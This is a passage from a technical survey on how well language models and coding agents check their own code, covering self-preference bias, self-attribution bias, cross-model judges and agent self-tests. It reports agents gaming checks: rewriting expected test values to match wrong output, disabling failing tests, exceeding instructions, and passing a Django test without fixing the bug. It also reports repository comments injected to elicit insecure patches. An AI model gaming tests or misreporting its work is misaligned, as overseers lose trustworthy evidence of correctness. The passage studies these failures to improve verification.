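A stricter prompt can reduce general leniency, but it also causes more false rejections. Ordinary software can remove much of an author's style, and a fresh context removes the conversation that causes self-attribution bias. None of these gives the model knowledge it lacked when it wrote the code, so own-error dependence is the hardest of the four problems to remove.

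#### How much style matters

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models recognise their own code. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were shown Python solutions one at a time and had to classify each as their own or not. Their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the models had to pick their own solution out of a pair, most tended to choose the longer one. A model whose code was usually longer therefore seemed good at recognising its own work, and a model that wrote short code scored well below chance. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one.

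Barkhordar and Thapa also asked models which of two solutions was better, without saying who wrote them. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own code. That preference disappeared after a program removed comments, docstrings and type hints and renamed local variables, none of which changed the test results. Haiku probably preferred its own code because it was well documented.

A pass/fail validator may be less prone to this problem because it doesn't compare its own work with another model's. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that models favoured themselves much more when choosing between two answers than when judging one answer against separate criteria. They made that comparison using instructions such as "no commas", not code.

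### The same patch, presented as the model's own

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can show a model identical code in different places. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, gave models real bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from open-source repositories, and asked for patches. The benchmark's tests determined which patches worked. The models then rated how likely the patches were to be correct, on a ten-point scale, in three settings:

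- In a fresh context, the patch appears in the user's message.
- In the previous-turn setting, the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn setting, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counted as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

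| Who rates GPT-5's patches | Fresh context | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked the broken patch above the working one in about 1 in 100 pairs when it rated them in a fresh context. The error rate rose to about 11 in 100 when it rated each patch in the same reply that produced it, because its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. A pipeline that passes every patch rated 7 or above would therefore pass more broken patches.

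The bias can have a larger effect on approval decisions. Khullar and colleagues inserted repository comments that told the coding model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that complied. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch. Giving models more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

Naming the author made little difference. Khullar and colleagues tried fresh-context prompts that attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across the three prompts. Telling a validator "another developer wrote this" is therefore unlikely to help if the code is still in the model's own earlier reply.

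*Self-Correction Bench* (2025), an older test, found something similar in models that were correcting text rather than giving verdicts. The models often corrected an error that came from someone else but left the identical error alone in their own output. This "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for 14 open models, and found that adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but did not look for them unprompted.

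#### Why a fixed test set hides the bias

Developers usually test a validator on saved examples, many written by people or other models, and the results can mislead them. In the second row of the table, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches almost perfectly even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that asking for a rating as a follow-up question is harmless, and might set the approval threshold too low for a model that rates its own patches.

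The two rows differ in both the rating model and the patch's author, so the table alone doesn't prove that authorship explains the difference. Khullar and colleagues also had many models rate one another's patches, and the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own. In their tests of agents that handle emails and pop-ups, however, models also underestimated the risk of actions they hadn't generated.

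The fix is to check the code in a new conversation, with the code in the user's message, and to test the validator on code that the same model has just written. A new conversation costs more than a follow-up question, which can reuse the model's stored processing of the earlier conversation.

A fresh context may not help every kind of review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 artifacts, ten of them code, each with five planted errors. Its F1 score, which falls when the reviewer misses planted errors or reports others, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the artifact. The difference could easily be due to chance.

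That comparison is weak evidence against using a fresh context. The fresh session also lacked the original request, so two things changed at once, and Song had no raw model output to check the records of Claude's reviews against. Claude had also planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions, whereas self-attribution bias would make it more likely to approve mistakes it had made without noticing.

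### When the checker repeats the author's mistake

A model can still be worse at catching its own errors in a fresh context, where it no longer treats the work as its own. This effect is hard to measure because some models' errors are harder for any checker to find. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the flawed steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's result may reflect errors that are harder to find rather than a bias toward itself.

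*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects, though with medical images instead of code. Six small open models answered questions about images such as X-rays and tissue samples, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they approved 71.0% of the wrong answers.

To test whether this was only general leniency, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without showing which model had written each answer. They then fitted a statistical model that accounted for how lenient each checker was and how easily each author's errors passed. All six models were still more likely to approve their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

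Odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. If a checker approves 60% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of approval are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise its approval rate for its own comparable errors to 78%, and a ratio of 8.53 would raise it to 93%.

The models probably misread the image in the same way twice. Self-attribution can't explain the result, because each judgment took place in a fresh context with no named author. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases, so premise 3 is false for these models and questions.

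#### Own errors in code

The best comparable evidence for code comes from Pombal and colleagues. Twelve models, the newest from 2025, wrote solutions to 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The models then judged whether each solution satisfied each of the hidden tests, 5,685 in all. For each judge, the researchers calculated:

ratio = false approval rate on its own code / average false approval rate on code from unrelated models

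A ratio of 1 means that the judge treats its own failures the same as others' failures. Eight of the 12 models had ratios clearly above 1.

| Judge | Ratio | Share of all verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.97 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 77% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 65% |

GPT-5's ratio is alarming, but GPT-5 may still reject most of its own failures. A ratio of 20 could come from false approval rates of 20% on its own code and 1% on other models' code, or from 2% and 0.1%. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, so its rate on other models' code was probably very low, and dividing by a very small number gives a large ratio.

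The ratio also doesn't account for which model wrote the code. GPT-5 fails fewer tests than weaker models do, and the tests it fails are likely to involve subtle errors that any judge would find hard. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for problem difficulty, but their ratios are less informative than the odds ratios of Jin and colleagues, which adjust directly for each author's errors. Pombal and colleagues' results do show that judging against objective tests isn't enough to prevent self-preference.

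### A question that could prove the answer wrong

Asking a model to judge its answer again mostly repeats the original problem. Jin and colleagues argue that the checker needs a narrower question, whose answer could show that the first one was wrong. Their method, MirageCheck, applies to answers that the model has already approved. It has three stages, each of which uses the same model in a fresh context:

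1. **Contrast.** The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
2. **Measure.** A new call sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what is there.
3. **Bind.** Another call receives this record and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the record supports. The approval stands only if the record supports the first answer.

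In the refund example, one version of the function might take cents and the other dollars. The neutral question would be "How much does `refunded_cents` increase when `amount` is 42?" For code, the second stage doesn't need a model, because a program can run the call and report 42. The description specifies a refund of $42, or 4200 cents, so the original approval would be overturned.

Jin and colleagues compared MirageCheck with several other methods. The table shows their results averaged over the six models and five image sets, with false rejection rates calculated from the published averages.

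| Method | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-checking | 73% | 16% |
| Answering again and comparing | 90% | 5% |
| Describing the image before seeing the answer | 59% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% |

MirageCheck nearly halved the false approvals but more than doubled the false rejections. It still separates correct answers from wrong ones better than ordinary self-checking does. The share of correct answers it approves is 22 percentage points higher than the share of wrong answers it approves, compared with 11 points for ordinary self-checking. On the hardest of the five sets, however, it was no better by this measure. When the researchers used it in a five-round loop in which the model revised its answers, accuracy stayed at about 41%, whereas it fell to 39% with ordinary self-checking.

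All three stages contributed. On a subset of pathology images, removing the Contrast stage raised the false approval rate from 53% to 72%, and removing the Measure stage raised it to 69%. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for code, but code is more promising in one respect, because running a function gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the code. In MirageCheck, the model that misread an image also takes the measurement.

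#### Solving the problem first

Having a model answer again and comparing its two answers worked badly on medical images because the second answer usually repeated the mistake. The method worked very well on school maths problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Qwen3-4B approved 65% of the wrong answers when it judged them directly, but only about 1% when it first solved each problem without seeing the answer and accepted only a match.

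Zhou's experiment gave the checker an advantage over the author that the medical experiment did not. Qwen3-4B wrote the answers with its reasoning switched off and got only 21% right, but it solved 93% of the problems correctly when it acted as the checker.

Zhou found the same limit in code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them. Zhou measured how far the judge's approval rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed the tests. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before judging, this excess fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for the larger Qwen3-8B, but rose from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which had written the programs, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

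Checking whether two answers match is also harder for code than for maths, since two correct functions can look different. A pipeline can run both on the same inputs, as Clover does, but matching outputs may only mean the model made the same mistake twice.

### Verifier gain: does another model do better?

If a model misses its own mistakes, the obvious alternative is to have another model check them. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a checker by its verifier gain:

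verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Verifier gain is the share of approved answers that are correct (precision) minus the share of all answers that are correct (solver accuracy). If 30% of a model's functions are correct and 53% of the functions that pass the check are correct, the verifier gain is 23 percentage points. A checker that approves everything has a gain of zero because its precision equals the solver accuracy.

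The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the pipeline kept generating until a solution passed. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate on 144 combinations of solver and checker, with up to ten attempts per problem, and it matched the actual improvement well.

They then compared models checking their own answers, answers from others in their family (such as a large Llama checking a small one), and answers from a different family. Self-checking produced the smallest gains and checking across families the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate checkers overall, but approved more wrong answers when checking their own work or that of models in the same family. Further training in reasoning made Qwen models better at checking other families but reduced their gain from checking themselves.

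Some of this pattern may come from differences in how much room there is to improve. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from checking its own work. When it checks a weaker model that is right 40% of the time, there are up to 60 points to gain, and the weaker model's errors are probably easier to see. A strong model's gains from self-checking would therefore look small next to its gains from checking others even if it did not favour its own work.

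A further analysis by Lu and colleagues is less open to this objection. They measured how similar two models' written solutions were and found that checkers approved more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This held both within and across model families, so whether the checker comes from a different family matters less than whether it solves problems differently.

#### A different family can be worse

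Zhou's experiment with generated code shows that choosing a checker from another model family does not guarantee that it will reject flawed code. Qwen3-1.7B, which had not been trained against any judge, wrote one solution to each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and about 30% of the valid programs passed the tests. Three models judged the programs without seeing the tests. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Zhou's published rates.

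| Judge | Relation to the author | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Approved programs that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | The author itself | 44.5% | 12% | 46% | 16 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | Different family | 60.0% | 13% | 38% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Same family, larger | 25.7% | 5% | 61% | 31 points |
| All three must approve | | 16.4% | 13–30% | 65–70% | 35–39 points |

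Gemma is from a different family than the model that wrote the programs and has seven times as many parameters, but it approved more wrong programs than the author did. The best single judge was a larger model from the same family as the author. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, was of no use with either of two prompts, because a strict prompt made it reject nearly everything and a more balanced one made it approve 92% of the wrong programs.

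These results don't contradict the averages of Lu and colleagues, who found a tendency across many pairs of models on tasks other than code, but they do mean that a developer can't choose a checker by its family alone. Qwen3-8B was presumably the better checker because it could solve more of the problems, which outweighed whatever it shared with the model that wrote the code.

Requiring all three judges to approve a program cut the false approval rate, but 16.4% of wrong programs still passed. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 7% would have passed. The share of approved programs that were correct was only slightly higher than with Qwen3-8B alone, and using all three judges took three times as many calls.

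Models from different families also make similar mistakes when they write code. In the Python translation experiment, Reddy and colleagues compared which functions each model got wrong and found an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. On a few functions that involved division, at least eight of the 11 models failed whatever the prompt. A model that would have written the same bug may not notice it in another model's code.

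#### Two reviews instead of one

Adding a second model to self-checking might still help. Song had GPT-5.4 review the same 30 artifacts and counted how many of the 150 planted errors each pair of reviews found. Two fresh-context reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the artifacts, found 64 (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

Much of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing these artifacts rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The results also varied between runs. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

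For code alone, Claude did better at reviewing its own work in a fresh context than GPT-5.4 did as an outside reviewer, with an F1 score of 40.7% compared with 37.2%, even though GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors but reported more faults that matched none of them. Some of those may have been real defects that nobody had planted, but Song's scoring counts them as false positives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another family, found fewer errors than Claude, so replacing a capable author with a weaker outside reviewer is not a good way to check code.

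## Self-checks by coding agents on whole tasks

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands and receives the output, often for dozens of steps. When it checks its own work, it not only gives a pass/fail verdict but also chooses what to test, writes and runs the test, interprets the output, repairs apparent faults and decides when to stop.

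Running the code shows what it does, but the agent itself decides what the output should be. Agents also tend to stop once their tests pass, so a final pass may only mean that the agent kept changing the code or the tests until nothing failed. The agent usually checks its code in the same conversation where it wrote it, so self-attribution bias could also make it more lenient.

### Ten agents checking their first attempts

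*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Each model attempted every task three times. The basic instructions didn't tell the agents to test their work.

For each run, three language models read the record, found the first solution complete enough to submit, and judged whether the agent's next checks exposed an error. Luo and colleagues then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on the result. This let them compare what the agent's own checks showed with whether the solution was correct.

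| Measure | Definition | Average over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification attempted | Share of first solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
| Errors detected | Share of incorrect solutions whose check exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions passed | Share of correct solutions whose check exposed no error | 90.3% |
| Reliability of an alarm | Share of solutions with an exposed error that were incorrect | 92.7% |
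| Reliability of a pass | Share of solutions with no exposed error that were correct | 51.5% |
| Errors repaired | Share of incorrect solutions with an exposed error that the agent eventually got right | 49.4% |

Fewer than 1% of the checks gave no usable result, so the false approval rate was about 38% and the false rejection rate was between 9% and 10%.

An error counted as "detected" if a command printed output that contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it. The agents therefore noticed at most 61.4% of the incorrect solutions at this point, and some repairs may have failed because the agent never saw the problem. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 runs reviewed by people, the three labelling models got all the labels right 77% to 87% of the time.

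The study scores only the first round of checks, but later rounds also helped. The average share of correct solutions rose from 31.9% at the first attempt to 57.3% at the end. Repairing errors exposed in the first round accounts for about 18.5 of those 25 points, and later checks presumably exposed the errors behind most of the rest.

Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their errors. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, detected 70% of its incorrect solutions and GPT-5.5 only 50%, probably because GPT-5.5's remaining errors were subtler. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75% of the errors it detected, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a model's repair rate and its final accuracy, which is partly expected because every successful repair raises final accuracy.

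### Why alarms were more reliable than passes

Part of the gap between the reliability of alarms (92.7%) and passes (51.5%) arises because only about a third of the first attempts were correct. With that mix, even a check no better than chance would usually be right when it raised an alarm and wrong when it passed a solution. If the check's error rates stayed the same but half the solutions were correct, alarms would be right about 86% of the time and passes about 70%. If two thirds were correct, passes would be more reliable than alarms, at about 83% compared with 75%.

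Two of the ten models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came close to an even split between right and wrong first attempts, with 49% right for each. Their fail verdicts were correct 87% and 85% of the time, and their pass verdicts 64% and 67%. A gap remains between the two kinds of verdict, but it is much smaller than the average over all ten models.

Alarms are more reliable than passes partly because of the checks themselves. An alarm needs only one visible failure, such as a crash, a missing file or an output that contradicts the task, and correct code rarely produces one. A pass means only that the agent found no failure in what it checked. In one run, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof and compile it. The compiler rejected the first version and accepted the second. That pass was conclusive because the compiler checks the entire proof, but few checks are that thorough. Under the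 study's labelling rules, confirming that an output file exists counts as a pass if no other check fails, so some passes were bound to be weak evidence that the code was correct.

A failed test is a less reliable sign of a bug when the model worked out the expected values itself. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and these suites accepted the correct human implementation in 30% to 56% of cases.

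### When the last test passes

For a pipeline, an agent's last check matters more than its first, because the pipeline receives the code at the end. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the code in that final state. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in 263 stages, and each stage extends the code the agent wrote in earlier stages. Hidden tests check the new behaviour after every stage, but the agent never learns the results.

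The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. The table shows how often the hidden tests for the new behaviour also passed in those stages.

| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| The agent's last test passed | 52.7% |
| The agent's last test failed | 45.2% |
| All stages after a failed stage | 22.6% |
| The agent's last test passed, after a failed stage | 24.5% |

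Knowing that the agent's tests passed adds about two percentage points to the chance that the code works. The counts imply that about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests had ended with a passing self-test, compared with about 77% of the stages that succeeded. The signal was still weak when Wang and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing agents on the same stage of the same task. The hidden tests passed in 52.9% of cases after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the study, the two rates over all its stages were 68.6% and 68.1%.

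These final alarms look much worse than the ones in the terminal study, but the two studies examine the agent at different points. After a first check, an agent that sees a clear error usually tries to fix it, so the failures that remain when it stops are mostly ones it has decided to ignore. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent described the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 (87.5%). Some of those dismissals were probably right, since almost half of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests. The agent could have checked whether a failure was old by running the same test on the stage's starting code, but it did so in only 23 of the 321.

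Agents also rarely went back to their earlier work, though they usually repaired the errors they noticed there. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

### How a test repeats its author's mistake

When an agent writes both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, a refund function and its test might both use dollars when the shop wanted cents.

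Wang and colleagues found 239 stages like this, in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, the previous stage (if there was one) had succeeded, and the hidden tests still failed. The agent had written incorrect logic or misread the specification in 54% of them, and had missed a case or built only part of the behaviour in another 24%. The first author examined 60 of these stages. In 46, the current or earlier specifications stated or implied what the hidden test expected, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code, so the specifications did not cause the failures.

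In about 18% of the stages that failed the hidden tests, the tests didn't compile, most often because the agent had left out a required name or used the wrong types. An agent's own tests can't reveal a wrong name, because they call the function by the name the agent chose.

A model's choice of test inputs can also hide an error. Yin and colleagues describe a checking program written by Qwen3.7 Plus that treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the task specified a default value. Every valid example in the model's own tests supplied the argument, so the tests didn't reveal the mistake.

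A strong agent can also write correct code and still test it poorly. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the building agent's programs passed all the hidden tests. One program correctly tied each idempotency key (a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice) to a particular user, but none of the agent's tests covered this. When the researchers changed the program to tie the keys to the session instead, the agent's tests all still passed, but an independent verifier caught the fault. The tests had a gap, rather than repeating a misreading in the code, and that gap would matter as soon as someone changed the code.

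Tests written by other people can also mislead. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django bug where `flush()`, which should make waiting output appear at once, did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point. A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, passed the test by making every write trigger a flush, but left `flush()` itself broken. Its patch also crashed on output objects that have no flush method, which had worked before.

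### Six ways a self-check fails

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) sorted failed self-checks into types. Their 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, which predicts how an object bends or stretches by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models worked on the tasks as agents and submitted 249 wrong programs. Language models then classified what had gone wrong with the checks for each of these programs, and could give a program several labels.

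| What went wrong | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a regular cube. The solver failed on a distorted shape. |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 confirmed properties such as symmetry and took them as proof that the whole formulation was right. |
| The code and the expected values shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading in its tests. |
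| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests passed, and the new version gave impossible negative values. |
| The test tolerated too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error bigger than the expected answer, so a result of zero would have passed. |

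The first two problems occurred together in 55% of cases. A general check on the refund function might confirm that `refunded_cents` goes up after a refund, but that check would pass whether the value rises by 42 or by 4200.

Gaps in the tests were far more common than errors shared by the code and the tests. However, Hamdi and colleagues classified only failed submissions. Successful agents may also have tested too few cases but written correct code, so the percentages don't show how much each problem raises the risk of failure. The categories also take some judgment to apply. The three models that assigned the labels agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

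A pipeline can prevent some of these failures with ordinary code. It can record which version passed the tests and reject any other, which would stop an agent from submitting code it had changed after the last test. Fourteen of the 15 cases of such late changes came from a simple agent system that required the most recent run to finish without an error but didn't check that the agent was submitting the code it had run. A pipeline can also flag any change to an expected value and require a reason based on the task. The flag wouldn't prove the new value wrong, but it would keep the change from going unnoticed.

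#### Giving the tests to another agent

Hamdi and colleagues also tried splitting the work between two agents. A coder wrote the program, and a tester wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next and sent written feedback, and only it could approve the final submission.

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched a known solution almost exactly. GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, then tried other loads and shapes and found failures. One test moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved by that amount too, but it didn't. Fable traced this failure to a wrong derivative and corrected it, and the final version passed both the tester's 27 checks and the official ones.

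With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 for Astra alone. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, only one more than for Fable alone. The single-model results come from one response without running any code, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a second agent from the benefit of running and revising the program.

### Telling the agent to assume its patch is wrong

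If agents approve too much of their own work, one obvious response is a harsher review. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model from 2025, on 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. After submitting a patch, the agent received a long prompt that began with "assume it is wrong until you prove otherwise". The prompt instructed the agent to act as a hostile reviewer, work out the correct result from the bug report instead of the current code, test unusual inputs and look for damage elsewhere. The agent repeated this review up to three times.

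The prompt addresses most of the problems in the finite element study, but it didn't increase the number of bugs fixed. The agent fixed 184 bugs with the reviews and 189 in a separate run with a single attempt and no review, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviews took more than four times as many steps, and between 78% and 85% of them changed no code.

A different method did much better. For each patch, the agent writes a script meant to reproduce the bug, and the system runs it with and without the patch. The script should fail without the patch and pass with it. If it passes both times, it never triggered the bug, so the result is no evidence that the patch works, and the system abandons that location in the code. The full method also searches up to eight combinations of location and repair approach. Mohsin and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributed.

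| Version | Bugs fixed (of 500) | Steps per bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 264 (52.8%) | 503 |
| Without stopping early after strong evidence | 264 (52.8%) | 728 |
| Without checks on existing tests and on whether the changed lines ran | 261 (52.2%) | 511 |
| Without abandoning locations | 256 (51.2%) | 598 |
| Four combinations instead of eight | 246 (49.2%) | 452 |
| Without the run that removes the patch | 237 (47.4%) | 665 |
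| Eight attempts without this method | 234 (46.8%) | 1,179 |
| Single attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 219 |
| Hostile self-review | 184 (36.8%) | 1,029 |

Removing the second run lowered the result the most, almost to that of eight ordinary attempts. This is probably because the second run gives the agent a fact it can't explain away, whereas a review prompt only makes the same model think again.

The method still can't catch a misunderstanding shared by the test and the patch. Suppose the refund function correctly takes cents, but an agent misreads a complaint and changes it to take dollars. A test that sends 42 and expects 4200 will fail on the old code and pass on the new code, even though the patch is wrong.

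Training can also improve the tests a model writes. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded a model for writing tests that rejected deliberately broken versions of a patch. Before training, the model's typical test contained no assertions, so it could fail only if the code crashed. On a fixed set of patches, training reduced the false approval rate from 30% to 13% and the false rejection rate from 32% to 20%. The tests were less effective on real mistakes by other systems and still approved 26% of those faulty patches.

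Luo and colleagues trained models on demonstrations in which a stronger model took over a weaker model's first solution, checked it and repaired it. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on terminal tasks from 46% to 63%. Training on solutions the stronger model wrote from start to finish raised it only to 55%. Across three models, first attempts also improved, so better checking and repair account for only part of the gain.

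### A model judge after builds and tests

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a system that changes code across thousands of software components. Before the agent can propose a change, the system formats, builds and tests the code. The agent can request these checks but has no information about what they consist of or how they work. A language model then receives the original instructions and the changed lines, and can veto the result.

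Spotify added this judge because some agents went beyond their instructions, for example by reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. Builds and tests are poor at detecting such changes. Disabling a failing test even makes the test run look better, but a judge given the changed lines can detect that the test was disabled.

Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about one in four. The agent recovered in about half of those, so roughly one session in eight ended with a veto it couldn't resolve. The judge most often vetoed a session because the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

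These figures don't show how accurate the judge was, because Spotify had not yet evaluated it. A veto rate of a quarter could come from a judge that stops many bad changes or from one that blocks many good ones. "Recovered" presumably means that the judge accepted a later version, which an agent could achieve by undoing a useful change.

Later accounts suggest that false rejections were a problem. *QCon London 2026*, a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, describes a judge that was too rigid and blocked valid changes. A summary by ZenML is more favourable. It credits the judge with raising the success rate from 20–30% to about 80% in early versions, and explains that Spotify removed it later, once the underlying models had improved. Both accounts could be true, since a strict judge helps most when the agent makes many mistakes and hinders it when most of its changes are sound.

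## Whether the corrected artifact is better

A fail verdict applies to the artifact that the validator read. The corrected artifact that comes back with it is a new one that nobody has checked, and it may be no better than the original. There are four possible outcomes:

| Original | Corrected version | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Sound | The function now multiplies by 100, so a $42 refund pays $42. |
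| Flawed | Flawed | Only the comment in the function changes, so a $42 refund still pays 42 cents. |
| Sound | Sound | All three components used cents. The new function has different variable names. |
| Sound | Flawed | All three components used cents. The new function multiplies by 100, so a $42 refund pays $4,200. |

Quality rises when a flawed artifact becomes sound and falls when a sound one becomes flawed. The other two outcomes leave it unchanged.

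### When corrections lower quality

With p, a and b as before (the share of artifacts that are sound, and the shares of sound and flawed ones that pass), two more quantities describe the corrections:

- r is the share of rejected flawed artifacts that the correction makes sound
- d is the share of rejected sound artifacts that the correction breaks

If the pipeline adopts every correction that comes with a fail verdict, the share of sound artifacts changes by:

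net change = (1 − p)(1 − b)r − p(1 − a)d

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 artifacts, of which 900 are sound, and the validator passes 80% of the sound artifacts and 30% of the flawed ones. It rejects 70 of the 100 flawed artifacts and repairs half of them, or 35. It also rejects 180 sound artifacts, and if its corrections break 30% of those, 54 become flawed. The number of sound artifacts then falls from 900 to 881.

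The same validator helps a lot when the generator is weaker. If only 300 of the 1,000 artifacts are sound, the validator repairs 245 and breaks 18, so the number of sound artifacts rises to 527.

The net change is zero when p = (1 − b)r / ((1 − b)r + (1 − a)d), which is about 85% here. If a team kept the same validator but raised the share of sound artifacts its generator produces from 80% to 90%, the corrections would therefore go from a net gain to a net loss.

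### A repair that edits the test

Suppose the shop wants the refund function to take dollars, so the function is the faulty component. A validator that may revise any component could leave the function alone and return a new test:

```python
def test_refund():
    order = {'refunded_cents': 0}
    refund(order, 4200)                      # a refund of $42
    assert order['refunded_cents'] == 4200
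```

This test matches the function, so it passes. But an agent that reads the description will still send 42, the customer will still get 42 cents, and the test will no longer reveal the problem. If the validator also changes "dollars" to "cents" in the description, all three components agree, and only someone who knows what the shop wanted can find the mistake.

The refund prompt avoids this by asking only for a revised function. A pipeline that allows changes to tests can also run the original test on the corrected components.

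### The debate over self-correction

Early results on self-correction were encouraging. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, then criticised and rewrote it up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The gains were largest where quality was a matter of preference. For example, evaluators' preference for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25% to 75%.

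On maths problems, GPT-4's score only rose from 92.9% to 93.1% when it revised its own answers. The models couldn't tell when they were wrong, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good. The improvement grew to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time got worse on reasoning tasks when they corrected their own answers without outside feedback. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

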